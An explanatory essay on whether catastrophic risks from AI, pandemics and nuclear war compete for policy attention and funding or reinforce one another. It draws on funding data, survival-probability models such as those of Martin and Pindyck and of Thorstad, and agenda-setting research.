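# Do catastrophic risks compete for policy attention and funding, or reinforce one another?

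## The question and how it can be tested

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, whose signatories declared in a single sentence that the world should make it a priority to prevent AI from causing human extinction. They compared the danger to other "societal-scale risks", naming pandemics and nuclear war. A societal-scale or catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or ruin a large part of humanity. Governments, foundations and universities had worked on pandemics and nuclear war for decades. The newer concern about advanced AI raised the question of whether people in those fields would now get less attention, money and staff, or more.

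Roose (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared that prize and led AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of release. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories also included professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology. Another signatory, Angela Kane, had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. Presumably these people did not expect the comparison to seriously harm their own fields, though a signature is weak evidence of what they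 expected.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of thirty proposals would have diluted the message. The resulting 22-word statement contains no budget or ranking, so people could agree with it without giving anything up. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement, and a 2024 survey in which about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. These results don't measure trade-offs, because the statement doesn't mention what would be cut to pay for the new priority.

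### Three fields and who pays for them

AI safety is research and policy meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse or loss of control. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to make them act as people intend, and draft rules for the companies that build them. Those companies employ many of the researchers, and governments run testing bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the largest funder among foundations; its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Companies, governments and charities sometimes support the same project, as with the UK institute's Alignment Project, which pools contributions from charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

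Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. It includes watching for new pathogens, stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, writing safety rules for laboratories, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Governments pay for most of this through health, defence and agriculture budgets. Foundations, some of which also fund AI safety, pay for smaller and often more speculative projects. Coefficient Giving makes grants and invests in biosecurity companies. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, has hired a head of "bio-resilience".

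Nuclear risk reduction covers arms control, nonproliferation, crisis communication and related research, but not spending on the weapons themselves, which is vastly larger and often moves in the opposite direction. Governments pay the diplomats and inspectors, partly through dues to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Outside government, analysts at universities and think tanks depend on a few foundations and donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, runs a Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund alongside its Frontier AI Fund. Companies matter much less here than in AI safety because few have a commercial reason to pay for arms control, whereas AI developers have customers and regulators to reassure.

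### A fixed pot or a growing one

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, argue in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that catastrophic risks compete because attention and resources are scarce. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study every danger, and funders have to choose. People also copy one another's sense of what matters, so attention concentrates on a few issues. They conclude that making AI extinction a global priority would take attention and resources from other problems, which they expect to include climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. They compare the case to asteroid defence, which societies fund lightly because a bigger effort would draw resources from more pressing problems. They do not want research on AI extinction to stop, but they object to giving that risk the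 same rank as the older ones.

Attention and money are scarce, but scarcity alone does not show that catastrophic risks compete for them. A finite budget can still grow, and the money for AI safety may come from somewhere other than biosecurity or arms control, such as a fortune that its owner would otherwise have left invested.

Other critics argued about which risks should take priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and pointed out that COVID-19 was still circulating and that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. In the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argued that AI extinction grabs headlines and so draws attention away from other existential risks, including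 drug-resistant microbes. Both pieces discuss what deserves attention, without relying on any measurement of what biosecurity or nuclear work lost.

The opposite view is that concern about a new risk increases the total attention and funding for catastrophic risks. For example, someone who has never thought about catastrophe hears about AI risk, starts donating or legislating, and then learns about pandemics. Hendrycks said at the time that societies can manage several risks at once. In a second version of this view, the total stays the same but achieves more, because money spent on one danger builds something useful against others, such as an emergency command centre or a pool of officials who know how to run one. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, accepts that time and money are finite and concludes that this is a reason for a joined-up approach, since narrow specialisation wastes both.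 Price is writing about near-term and long-term dangers from AI, so applying the point to missiles and viruses requires further argument. Even Lazar and colleagues want institutions that reduce present AI risks and can also take on new ones.

A recent British project appears to have increased total funding for catastrophic risks. In October 2026, the UK government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and model access (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Whether it did increase the total depends on where ministers would otherwise have spent the £100 million.

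### An invented budget

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the change under study. *Crowding out* means that one field gets less than it would have if another field had not grown. *Share displacement* means only that a field's fraction of a total falls. People often confuse the two, but a hypothetical foundation with two programmes shows the difference.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
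|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $40m | $50m | $30m |
| AI safety | $10m | $75m | $45m |
| Total | $50m | $125m | $75m |
| Biosecurity's share | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Between years 1 and 2, the founder's stock rises sharply and the foundation gives away more. Biosecurity's funding rises by a quarter while its share halves, which is clearly share displacement. Whether it is also crowding out depends on how much biosecurity would have received in year 2 had AI safety stayed at $10 million, which the table doesn't show. If B\* is that amount and B is what biosecurity actually received in year 2, the effect of AI safety's growth on biosecurity is B − B\*.

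The same table is consistent with a loss, a gain or no effect. Suppose that without an interest in AI, the founder would have raised biosecurity funding to $70 million. The effect is then 50 − 70, a loss of $20 million, and AI safety crowded out biosecurity even though biosecurity's budget rose. Suppose instead that reading about AI prompted the extra giving, and that the founder would otherwise have kept the windfall in the bank and left biosecurity at $40 million. The effect is then a gain of $10 million, and AI is a *complement*, a risk whose presence on the agenda increases the attention or money another risk receives, or makes work on it more effective. If biosecurity would have received $50 million anyway, the effect is zero.

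In year 3 the founder's shares crash and the foundation cuts each programme by 40 percent. Both fields lose funding, but neither has harmed the other. The losses have a *common cause*, a third factor that moves several fields at once. Someone with data only for years 1 and 3 would see biosecurity down by $10 million and AI safety up by $35 million, which looks very much like a transfer.

A crash in AI companies' valuations is plausible, and it could reduce funding for more than one field. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major AI safety donors, including Moskovitz, have much of their wealth tied to AI, and asks how a drop of about 80 percent in the leading companies' valuations would affect funding. Moskovitz also funds biosecurity, so the same drop could shrink both fields. Rising valuations could also increase funding for both. Anthropic's seven co-founders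 say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, and if some of that reaches biosecurity, both fields will have gained from the same source of wealth.

Risks can compete for money only if it is *fungible*, meaning that its holder is free to move it from one purpose to another. If $35 million of the invented foundation's first biosecurity budget had come from a bequest for vaccine research only, the foundation could have moved at most $5 million of it to AI safety. The company contributions to the British laboratory are a real example of money that is not fungible, because a credit for running an AI model cannot pay a virologist's salary.

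### What would count as evidence

Money is the easiest of the contested resources to count, but attention, worry and staff are scarce too. A legislature has a limited number of sitting days, which donors cannot increase. Worry depends on individual psychology and may or may not have a limit. Funding can multiply within a year if a large gift arrives, while staff take a long time to train and may leave quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows who will work on testing AI models and on biosecurity protections, at an organisation that also runs a Nuclear Information Project. Whether those fellows are a loss to one field or shared expertise for several depends on what they would have done otherwise.

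A result about whether risks compete for one resource, such as public concern, does not show whether they compete for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review article, makes this point about an experiment in which people who read about AI extinction stayed just as concerned about AI's present harms. The finding is evidence against the simple claim that extinction risk distracts individuals from present harms, but it does not show whether the two compete for funding, expertise or a place on institutional agendas.

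Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) offer a usable method in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. For each effect that critics attribute to talk of AI extinction, they ask whether it exists, whether the talk caused it, and whether it draws effort away from anything else. Critics say, for example, that such talk drives investment in AI. Investment did surge, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the surge and the alarm. They find the claim that such talk distracts from other problems largely unsupported, though they allow that some trade-offs may exist. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI extinction risk. Their evidence concerns present-day AI harms such as deepfakes and bias, so it is only a partial guide to whether catastrophic risks compete or reinforce one another. A politician alarmed about rogue AI might well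 become more interested in deepfakes, which involve the same technology, and less interested in nuclear weapons.

Timing is the easiest evidence to collect for biosecurity and nuclear work. If a funder's nuclear grants began to shrink before AI safety began to grow, the growth probably did not start the decline, although a foundation can wind down one programme because it is already planning another. A later decline proves little by itself, because much else happened after 2023. Name changes can also mislead, since anyone who tracks the AI safety field by searching for old names will find a drop that never happened. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists three changes from 2025 alone: the UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, its US counterpart became CAISI, and Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving.

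Funders with several programmes, such as Coefficient Giving and Longview, provide better evidence on whether risks compete than totals for whole fields do, because a single decision-maker can move money from one risk to another. If a board cuts its nuclear programme, raises its AI programme by a similar amount, and could have spent the money on either, the natural reading is that AI crowded out nuclear work. If one foundation leaves nuclear work and an unrelated donor starts funding AI work, no money has passed between the fields, so any harm from one to the other must have been indirect, such as through analysts changing jobs.

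A natural experiment would be even better. In one, an event raises or lowers attention or funding for one risk for reasons unrelated to the others, so researchers can see whether attention and funding for the others change. COVID-19 is an obvious but imperfect candidate. Views on arms control or AI did not cause it, but it also disrupted government budgets and working life, and either disruption could have affected attention and funding for other risks on its own.

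The reasons funders give are the most direct evidence of their motives, but also the easiest to embellish. Few foundations would announce that they left nuclear policy because AI seemed more exciting, and a donor who wants to look broad-minded may describe an old biosecurity grant as part of a new AI strategy. An explanation is more credible if the funder wrote it before the decision, if it is a little embarrassing, and if it matches the grants. Claims that AI brought in new money need the same scrutiny. For example, a donor who credits AI with their interest in pandemics should have made few pandemic grants before that interest began.

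## Why the value of reducing one risk depends on the others

Suppose a planner controls all the money, wants humanity to survive the century, and never has to win a vote. Two independent dangers, with probabilities a and b, would each kill everyone. Humanity has to escape both, so its chance of survival is (1 − a)(1 − b). Now suppose a is 10 percent and a project would halve it.

| Other risk (b) | Survival without the project | Survival with it | Gain |
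|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 5% | 85.5% | 90.25% | 4.75 points |
| 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 2.5 points |

The project works equally well in every row, but its value halves in the last row because the other catastrophe destroys half of the worlds it saves. If someone else cuts b from 50 percent to 5 percent, the project's value rises from 2.5 points to 4.75. Reductions in the two risks are therefore complements in value, since reducing either one makes reducing the other more valuable.

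When the risks are small, the value of reducing one hardly depends on the others. A second risk of 5 percent lowers the project's value by 5 percent, and experts disagree about the size of the risks by far more than that. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) compares two groups' forecasts of the yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology. The specialists' figure is 140 times that of the superforecasters, who are generalists with a good record on short-term questions.

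A second danger makes a project to reduce the first less valuable, and work on the second danger restores some of that value. For example, a planner who learns of a large new threat that nobody can reduce should value biosecurity less than before. If somebody then finds a way to reduce the threat, biosecurity regains some of its value.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The two risks can still compete for money. If the planner has $100 million, any dollar spent on vaccines can't be spent on arms control, however well the two would work together.

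The best division follows a rule that economists use for almost any budget, which is to equalise marginal returns. If the last million dollars spent on pandemics buys more survival than the last million spent on nuclear war, the planner should move a million across, and keep moving money until the two are equal. Write a(x) for the first risk after spending x on it, and b(y) for the second after spending y. The planner then wants

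−a′(x) / (1 − a) = −b′(y) / (1 − b),

where a′ and b′ are the rates at which another dollar changes each risk. With small risks both denominators are close to 1, so the planner can simply compare risk reduction per dollar. Coefficient Giving tries to follow a version of this rule across its causes.

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) solve the problem exactly for a simplified case in which every dollar spent on a risk achieves as much as the one before. Money should then go first to the risks with the lowest ratio of survival probability to "addressability", meaning the improvement that a given sum would buy. A smaller improvement can therefore be worth more than a larger one. Suppose the chance of surviving one danger is 4 percent and the chance of surviving another is 40 percent. Raising the first to 9 percent makes the chance of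 surviving both 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent), while raising the second to 80 percent makes it only 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

Their solution also shows how spending should change when someone discovers a new risk. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving each of two dangers, and spending the whole $100 million on either would raise the chance of surviving it to 75 percent. The planner gives each $50 million. The planner then learns of a third danger, which humanity has a 40 percent chance of surviving and which spending reduces just as effectively. The best division is now $60 million for the new danger and $20 million for each of the old ones. Each older programme loses 60 percent of its money, which is crowding out in the strict sense, but the planner is right to move the money because the chance of surviving all three dangers is then 16.6 percent, against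 15.6 percent under the old division.

How much funding the first two dangers lose to the third depends on how bad the third is and how much money can reduce it. If $100 million raised the chance of surviving the third danger by only 5 percentage points, the planner should give it nothing. A risk that nobody can reduce multiplies the chance of survival by the same factor however the planner divides the money, so it cannot change the best division. It could still lower total spending on reducing risks, because every project now buys less survival, which makes schools or hospitals look better by comparison.

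The older programmes also lose less if the budget can grow. If the planner can always find money for a project that meets a fixed standard, new money pays for work on the new danger, and the older programmes keep roughly the funding they had as long as they still meet the standard.

Using risks of 50 percent makes the arithmetic easy to follow but exaggerates how much the value of reducing one risk depends on the others. If each risk is only a few percent, multiplying the survival chances gives almost the same result as adding up the risk reductions, and the best choice in the model is usually to spend the whole budget on whichever risk is cheapest to reduce. The better reason for spreading money across risks is that a field's best projects tend to get funded first and later ones achieve less. The model leaves this out.

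Ordinary people spread money too evenly even by the model's standard. In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked 783 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three risks. Participants rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce more effectively, but they paid too little attention to how low the chance of survival was. A foundation board with the same habits might give a newly discovered danger a nearly equal share whether or not that was warranted. However, the participants were online volunteers responding to invented disasters, so the experiment is weak evidence about how boards behave.

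### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Many pandemics, and perhaps most nuclear wars, would leave survivors who could still suffer further losses. When a catastrophe would leave such survivors, the existence of other dangers can make preventing it more valuable.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, study disasters that destroy part of what a society consumes. They measure the benefit of preventing a disaster by *willingness to pay*, the largest fraction of consumption, now and in the future, that society would give up to prevent it. In their simplest example, a disaster will halve consumption at some future date, and society would give up 33 percent to prevent it. If a second disaster of the same size will also occur, society would give up 40 percent to prevent the first, because the second will leave people poorer, and a further loss hurts poorer people more.

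Now suppose that preventing either disaster costs 35 percent of consumption. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, since society would give up 40 percent to prevent either disaster alone, but society should pay for only one. After paying for the first, it would give up only 33 percent of its remaining consumption for the second, which costs 35 percent. On Martin and Pindyck's utility scale, where less negative is better, doing nothing scores −5, preventing one disaster scores −4.62 and preventing both scores −4.73.

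Their general rule restates each project's benefit and cost in units of utility. If w is the willingness to pay, τ the actual cost as a fraction of consumption, and η a measure of risk aversion, then

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1.

Society should choose the set of catastrophes to prevent that makes (1 + the sum of the Bs) / (the product of the (1 + K)s) as large as possible, where B is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K is the cost. Benefits add while costs multiply, so each extra project raises the cost of the others, and a planner cannot simply start with the best project and work down a list. For example, one catastrophe might have B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two others might each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, which gives a ratio of 2/1.5, or 1.33. Preventing all three gives 1.37, but preventing only the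 two smaller ones gives 1.41, the highest ratio of any set.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven actual dangers, which do not include AI, using inputs they describe as speculative. At a risk aversion of 2, society should avert five of them, including a mega-virus, nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, but not climate catastrophe or earthquakes. At a risk aversion of 4, society should avert climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, even though preventing bioterrorism would still be worth more than it costs.

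This is a rigorous case for considering catastrophes together, but it fits extinction badly. The model assumes that disasters strike independently and can recur, each time reducing the consumption of a society that survives. It counts deaths as an equivalent loss of consumption. Extinction, however, happens once and leaves nobody to whom the remaining resources could become more valuable. Martin and Pindyck also have to exclude disasters in which near-total losses are too likely, because at these levels of risk aversion utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

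The projects in the model are also very large. Preventing each of the seven dangers costs between 1 and 4 percent of all consumption, forever. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works when projects are few and small compared with the economy. Britain's £100 million for an AI and biosecurity laboratory will not make the country noticeably poorer, so it does not weaken the case for arms control in the way the model describes. If foundations or ministries trade these risks off against each other, the more likely reason is that their budgets are fixed.

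### Risks that return every century

Other dangers also lower the value of reducing any one extinction risk, and can lower it by a very large amount if they persist. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) shows this using an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by 1 percent of its level in every century, and assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. One version of their calculation put the cost at only $18 to $50 per year of life saved.

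Thorstad then adds other extinction risks to the estimate. If the total risk is 1 percent per century, the cost per year of life barely changes. If it is 20 percent, the cost rises about 400-fold, to between $7,100 and $20,000. Many governments would still pay that much, but Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100.

In the table at the start of this section, a 20 percent background risk would reduce a project's value by only a fifth. Thorstad's background risk has a much larger effect because it recurs every century. Raising it from 1 to 20 percent makes the expected future about twenty times shorter and leaves the project about a twentieth as many centuries in which to do good. Together, these two effects reduce the project's value by a factor of about 400.

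A project that reduces biological risk only in the present century loses less value. If b is the biological risk per century, r the total risk per century, f the fraction by which the project cuts b, and v the value of one century of human life, the project is worth f × v × b/r. Its value therefore depends on biological risk's share of the total. Suppose biological risk is 1 percent and all other risks add up to 1 percent. If the planner then becomes convinced that AI adds a permanent 8 percent, the biological share falls from a half to a tenth, so the project's value falls by four-fifths even though biological risk is still 1 percent.

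Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that, for extinction risks in general, the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to prevent it. People who care about their descendants can partly hedge against their own death by having children, but nobody can hedge against the death of everyone, so extinction risk always makes people more impatient and raises the rate at which they discount the future. On this reasoning, someone who comes to believe in a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction should value a benefit thirty years away at about 74 percent of what it would otherwise be worth.

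The point about discounting seems right, but the inference about prevention needs more support, because a bigger threat also gives prevention more risk to remove. Thorstad makes the general version of his argument in *High risk, low reward*, and in its simplest model the two effects cancel exactly. In that model, cutting this century's total risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value, whether the total is 2 percent or 20 percent.

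The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high only for a while. Supporters of this view, which they call the *time of perils* hypothesis, hold that humanity has acquired dangerous technologies before learning to manage them, and will be much safer if it gets through the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* calculates how much difference this would make. The table below gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of human life at their present value, if risk stays at 20 percent per century until the dangerous period ends.

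| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The paper compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and may as well enjoy the time left.

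The length of the dangerous period therefore determines how much one extinction risk should affect work on another. AI risk reduces the value of biosecurity modestly if the period is short, much as in the first table, and enormously if it is long. Thorstad doubts that it will be short. He considers whether humanity might grow wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might settle other planets, and he finds none of these likely to cut risk quickly or deeply enough. Colonies on Mars, for example, would protect humanity well against an asteroid but poorly against a hostile superintelligence.

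He leaves aside the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a large omission for anyone comparing these fields, because if the argument is right, it is very valuable both to keep people alive through biosecurity until AI can do this and to make sure that the AI is safe.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a safe future can dominate the calculation even if it is far from certain. Thorstad's conclusion requires the chance that risk ever falls to almost nothing to be tiny. The objection has force, because a one-in-ten chance of the best case in the table, which is worth 160 centuries, gives an expected value of at least 16 centuries even if the other cases are worth nothing. But nearly all of that value then comes from the most optimistic case, and it changes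 in proportion to a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

### Linked risks and shared projects

Real dangers are not independent, so work on one can change another. In the earlier example, the project that halves a from 10 percent to 5 adds 4.75 percentage points to the chance of survival if b stays at 5 percent. If the project also lowers b to 4 percent, it adds 5.7 points. Rules for AI models could reduce both risks in this way, since AI may make biological weapons easier to build.

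Reducing one risk can also increase another. If the project raises b from 5 percent to 10, the gain disappears, because the two risks have swapped sizes. Asteroid defence may be a real example. *High risk, low reward* points out that technology for deflecting asteroids could also send one towards Earth, and that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing it for that reason.

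Timing matters too. Clancy, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up science. The grants bring better medicine sooner, but also engineered viruses, perhaps before the defences that AI might later provide. Faster progress might still be safer overall if it shortens the dangerous period by making societies rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Whether the grants did good would depend on which technologies they sped up most.

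When one project reduces several risks, the planner should count all the benefits against a single cost. Martin and Pindyck therefore treat nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as one catastrophe if the same policy would prevent both. In their rough numbers, at a risk aversion of 4, preventing nuclear terrorism has a benefit of 0.58 and preventing bioterrorism a benefit of 0.28. Each costs 3 percent of consumption, and society should pay only to prevent nuclear terrorism. If one policy prevented both for the same 3 percent, the benefit would be 0.86, and society would prevent bioterrorism at no extra cost.

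A project that reduces several risks can also be worth funding even if it is not the best defence against any one of them. With risks of 10 percent and 5 percent, a project that cuts each by a tenth raises the chance of surviving both by about 1.4 percentage points. A project aimed only at the larger risk would have to cut it by about 15 percent to achieve the same gain.

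## How many dangers a political agenda can hold

The planner in the last section could weigh every danger at once, but legislatures, newsrooms and ministers cannot. Before a government acts on a risk, somebody usually has to hold a hearing on it, report it in the news or get a minister to make time for it. Around 1990, an American network's evening bulletin had about 22 minutes for news, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually carried seven or eight (Zhu 1992, *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*). The internet has since removed most limits on space, but readers have no more time, and congressional committees can still hold only a limited number of hearings. The number of issues that a public, newsroom or legislature can deal with at one time is its *agenda capacity*.

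A limit on the size of the agenda doesn't determine which issues lose time when a new one arrives. Suppose pandemic preparedness takes up 1 percent of a legislature's hearings, and AI grows from nothing to 3 percent. If every other subject loses time in proportion, preparedness falls to 0.97 percent, which nobody would notice. AI could take substantial time from preparedness only if the losses were concentrated, for example because the same committee handles both subjects. The House of Commons science committee co-wrote a report on Britain's handling of COVID-19 in 2021 and opened an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022. Each session on AI used time that the committee could have spent following up on its pandemic recommendations.

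### The issue-attention cycle

Attention to a danger can also fade when no other danger is competing for it. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public interest in a problem depends less on how bad the problem is than on a regular pattern of rising interest and growing boredom. He called this pattern the *issue-attention cycle* and divided it into five stages, which fit the recent history of pandemic preparedness fairly well.

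| Stage | What happens, according to Downs | Pandemic preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Some experts are alarmed, but the public isn't | Before 2020, Britain's official register of national risks ranks pandemic flu among the gravest, and few voters think about it |
| Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm | A dramatic event frightens people, who also believe that society can soon solve the problem | COVID-19 spreads in 2020, and vaccines follow within a year |
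| Realising the cost | People learn that a solution needs a lot of money and sacrifices by large groups | In 2021 the White House proposes spending about $65 billion on preparedness, and Congress never provides most of it |
| Gradual decline of interest | People become discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue appears | England ends the legal duty to self-isolate on February 24, 2022, the day Russia invades Ukraine |
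| Post-problem | Attention is low, with occasional revivals, but new institutions remain | In December 2022 Congress creates a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness |

Downs's account differs from the pandemic case in one important way, because he was writing about problems such as poverty and bad public transport, which hurt a minority all the time. He thought conditions were usually worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards. A pandemic hurts almost everyone for a while and then hurts far fewer people, so some of the decline in attention after 2021 was a reasonable response to fewer deaths. The decline is a mistake only where it extends to the next pandemic, which a milder COVID-19 does not make less likely.

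Downs also claimed that the institutions created at the height of concern almost always persist, so that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the American "War on Poverty", but the Nixon administration began dismantling it the year after he wrote, although some of its programmes survived elsewhere. A White House directorate for pandemics, set up after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, lasted only until 2018, when officials folded it into other offices. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) compared the cycle with the record of US federal organisations and found that organisational activity in a field peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. This supports Downs's view that attention produces institutions, but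 not his claim that they almost always persist.

If Downs is right, attention to pandemics would have fallen after 2021 even without AI chatbots. In his account, a newer issue does draw away people who are already losing interest, but that would probably explain only a small part of the fall.

AI may also compete for attention longer than most problems do. Downs expected problems to fade from public attention once they stopped being exciting, as American race relations did when riots left the television news. AI companies release new products every few months, and each release gives reporters another reason to write about AI. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have spent most of the time since the Cold War in Downs's last stage, returning to the news when a government tests or threatens to use one.

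### Tests of competition between issues

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk attributed the rise and fall of issues to competition. In their model, people promoting different problems compete in "public arenas", which include legislatures, courts, news organisations, films and private foundations. Each arena has a carrying capacity. In their examples, given by Maratea in *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, a newspaper has limited column space, a committee has time for a limited number of hearings, and a foundation has limited discretionary money. A problem does better if its advocates can present it dramatically, keep finding new angles on it, and win the backing of powerful interests. It also helps if the problem suits an arena's working habits and touches on wider cultural worries.

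AI has most of these advantages, while arms control has few because its main achievement is preventing things from happening. Success in one arena also tends to spread to others, so an issue that loses its place in the news may later lose hearings and grants. However, Hilgartner and Bosk proposed a model and suggested ways to test it, and did not measure how much attention one problem takes from another.

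Zhu tried to measure this. He studied the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, the three problems Americans named most often between June 1990 and April 1991. He collected 16 national polls on the country's most important problem and filled the gaps between them with straight-line estimates. He also counted each week's stories on the front page of the *New York Times* and on three networks' evening news.

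In his model, news about a problem wins over people who were worried about a rival problem, and news about the rival wins people back. Let P be the share of the public naming the problem, Q the share naming the rival, M the amount of news about the problem, and N the amount about the rival, all measured in the previous week. For each rival,

change in P = (b × M × Q) − (c × N × P),

where b and c are the strengths of the two effects. Under pure competition, both should be positive for every pair of issues.

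The deficit and the war competed for public attention. News of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 drew people away from the deficit, and a government shutdown in October drew them back. But news about either issue made people more worried about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters, who often speculated about economic damage when covering either subject. News about the recession seemed to draw people away from the other two issues, but the effect was not statistically significant.

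Zhu concluded that competition is the norm because four of the six relationships ran in the direction he predicted. The evidence is weaker than that count suggests, because only two of those four were statistically significant, and both of the relationships that ran the other way were significant too. Also, about two-thirds of the weekly opinion figures were estimates for the weeks between polls.

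Most research of this kind is also hard to interpret because of how polls are worded. When a poll asks for the single most important problem, the answers must add up to 100 percent, so the question itself produces share displacement. One issue's rise lowers the others even if nobody cares less about them. Zhu replies that people have a real limit too, since respondents who may name as many problems as they like name no more than four or five on average. That limit is a serious obstacle for nuclear war and pandemics, which must compete with prices, crime and health care for those few places.

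McCombs and Zhu (1995), in *Capacity, Diversity, and Volatility of the Public Agenda*, examined whether the number of issues the public could attend to at once had changed. They tracked answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question from 1954 to 1994 and checked some of the results against about 15,000 individual answers from three different years. They found no significant steady increase in the number of issues on the public's agenda, although attention had spread more widely across issues and issues came and went faster. They argued that education had made people aware of more problems without increasing the number they could attend to. According to Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political Agenda*, a later update by Edy and Meirick confirmed the wider spread of attention but found that the speed of turnover had changed little.

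The longest test, Peng and Zhu's *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (2022), covers Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020. They compared how pairs of issues rose and fell, and found that issues mainly competed and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over time. Issues involving "materialistic" values, which usually means economic and physical security, were more likely to compete, while those involving "postmaterialistic" values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise together. Pandemics and nuclear war threaten physical security, so this is weak evidence against the idea that they help each other. But two issues can also move in opposite directions without competing, because one event raises one and lowers the other. These three studies also share an author and a type of poll question, so they are not fully independent.

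Camargo and colleagues offer a measure that helps distinguish a widening agenda from one in which a new issue replaces an old one. They calculate the *effective number of issues* as 2^H, where H = −Σ p log₂ p and p is each issue's share of attention. Suppose the economy gets half of a newspaper's coverage, and health and defence get a quarter each. The effective number is 2.8. If AI then takes a quarter of the coverage from the economy, the four issues have equal shares and the number rises to 4, while health and defence lose nothing. If AI instead takes all of health's quarter, the number stays at 2.8. A rising number would show that the agenda had widened, but a researcher would still have to look at each issue to see which had lost attention.

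### Sudden shifts

These averages can hide short periods in which one issue takes over. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, argue that officials, academics and lobbyists supply governments with far more information about problems than anyone can use, much of it poor or biased. Policymakers therefore ignore most warnings for long periods and then give some of them too much weight. To test this, Jones and Baumgartner used the Policy Agendas data, which sort decades of US government activity by subject, and looked at the size of policy changes as well as their direction.

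In this research, most policy changes are usually tiny and a few are enormous, whereas most would be moderate if governments responded to each problem in proportion. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this pattern to limited human attention and to institutions that resist change until the pressure becomes very strong. In *Stability and Change in the Public's Policy Agenda*, Yildirim (2022) looked for the same pattern in public opinion, using nearly a million Americans' answers from 1939 to 2015 about the most important problem, and also described sudden shifts.

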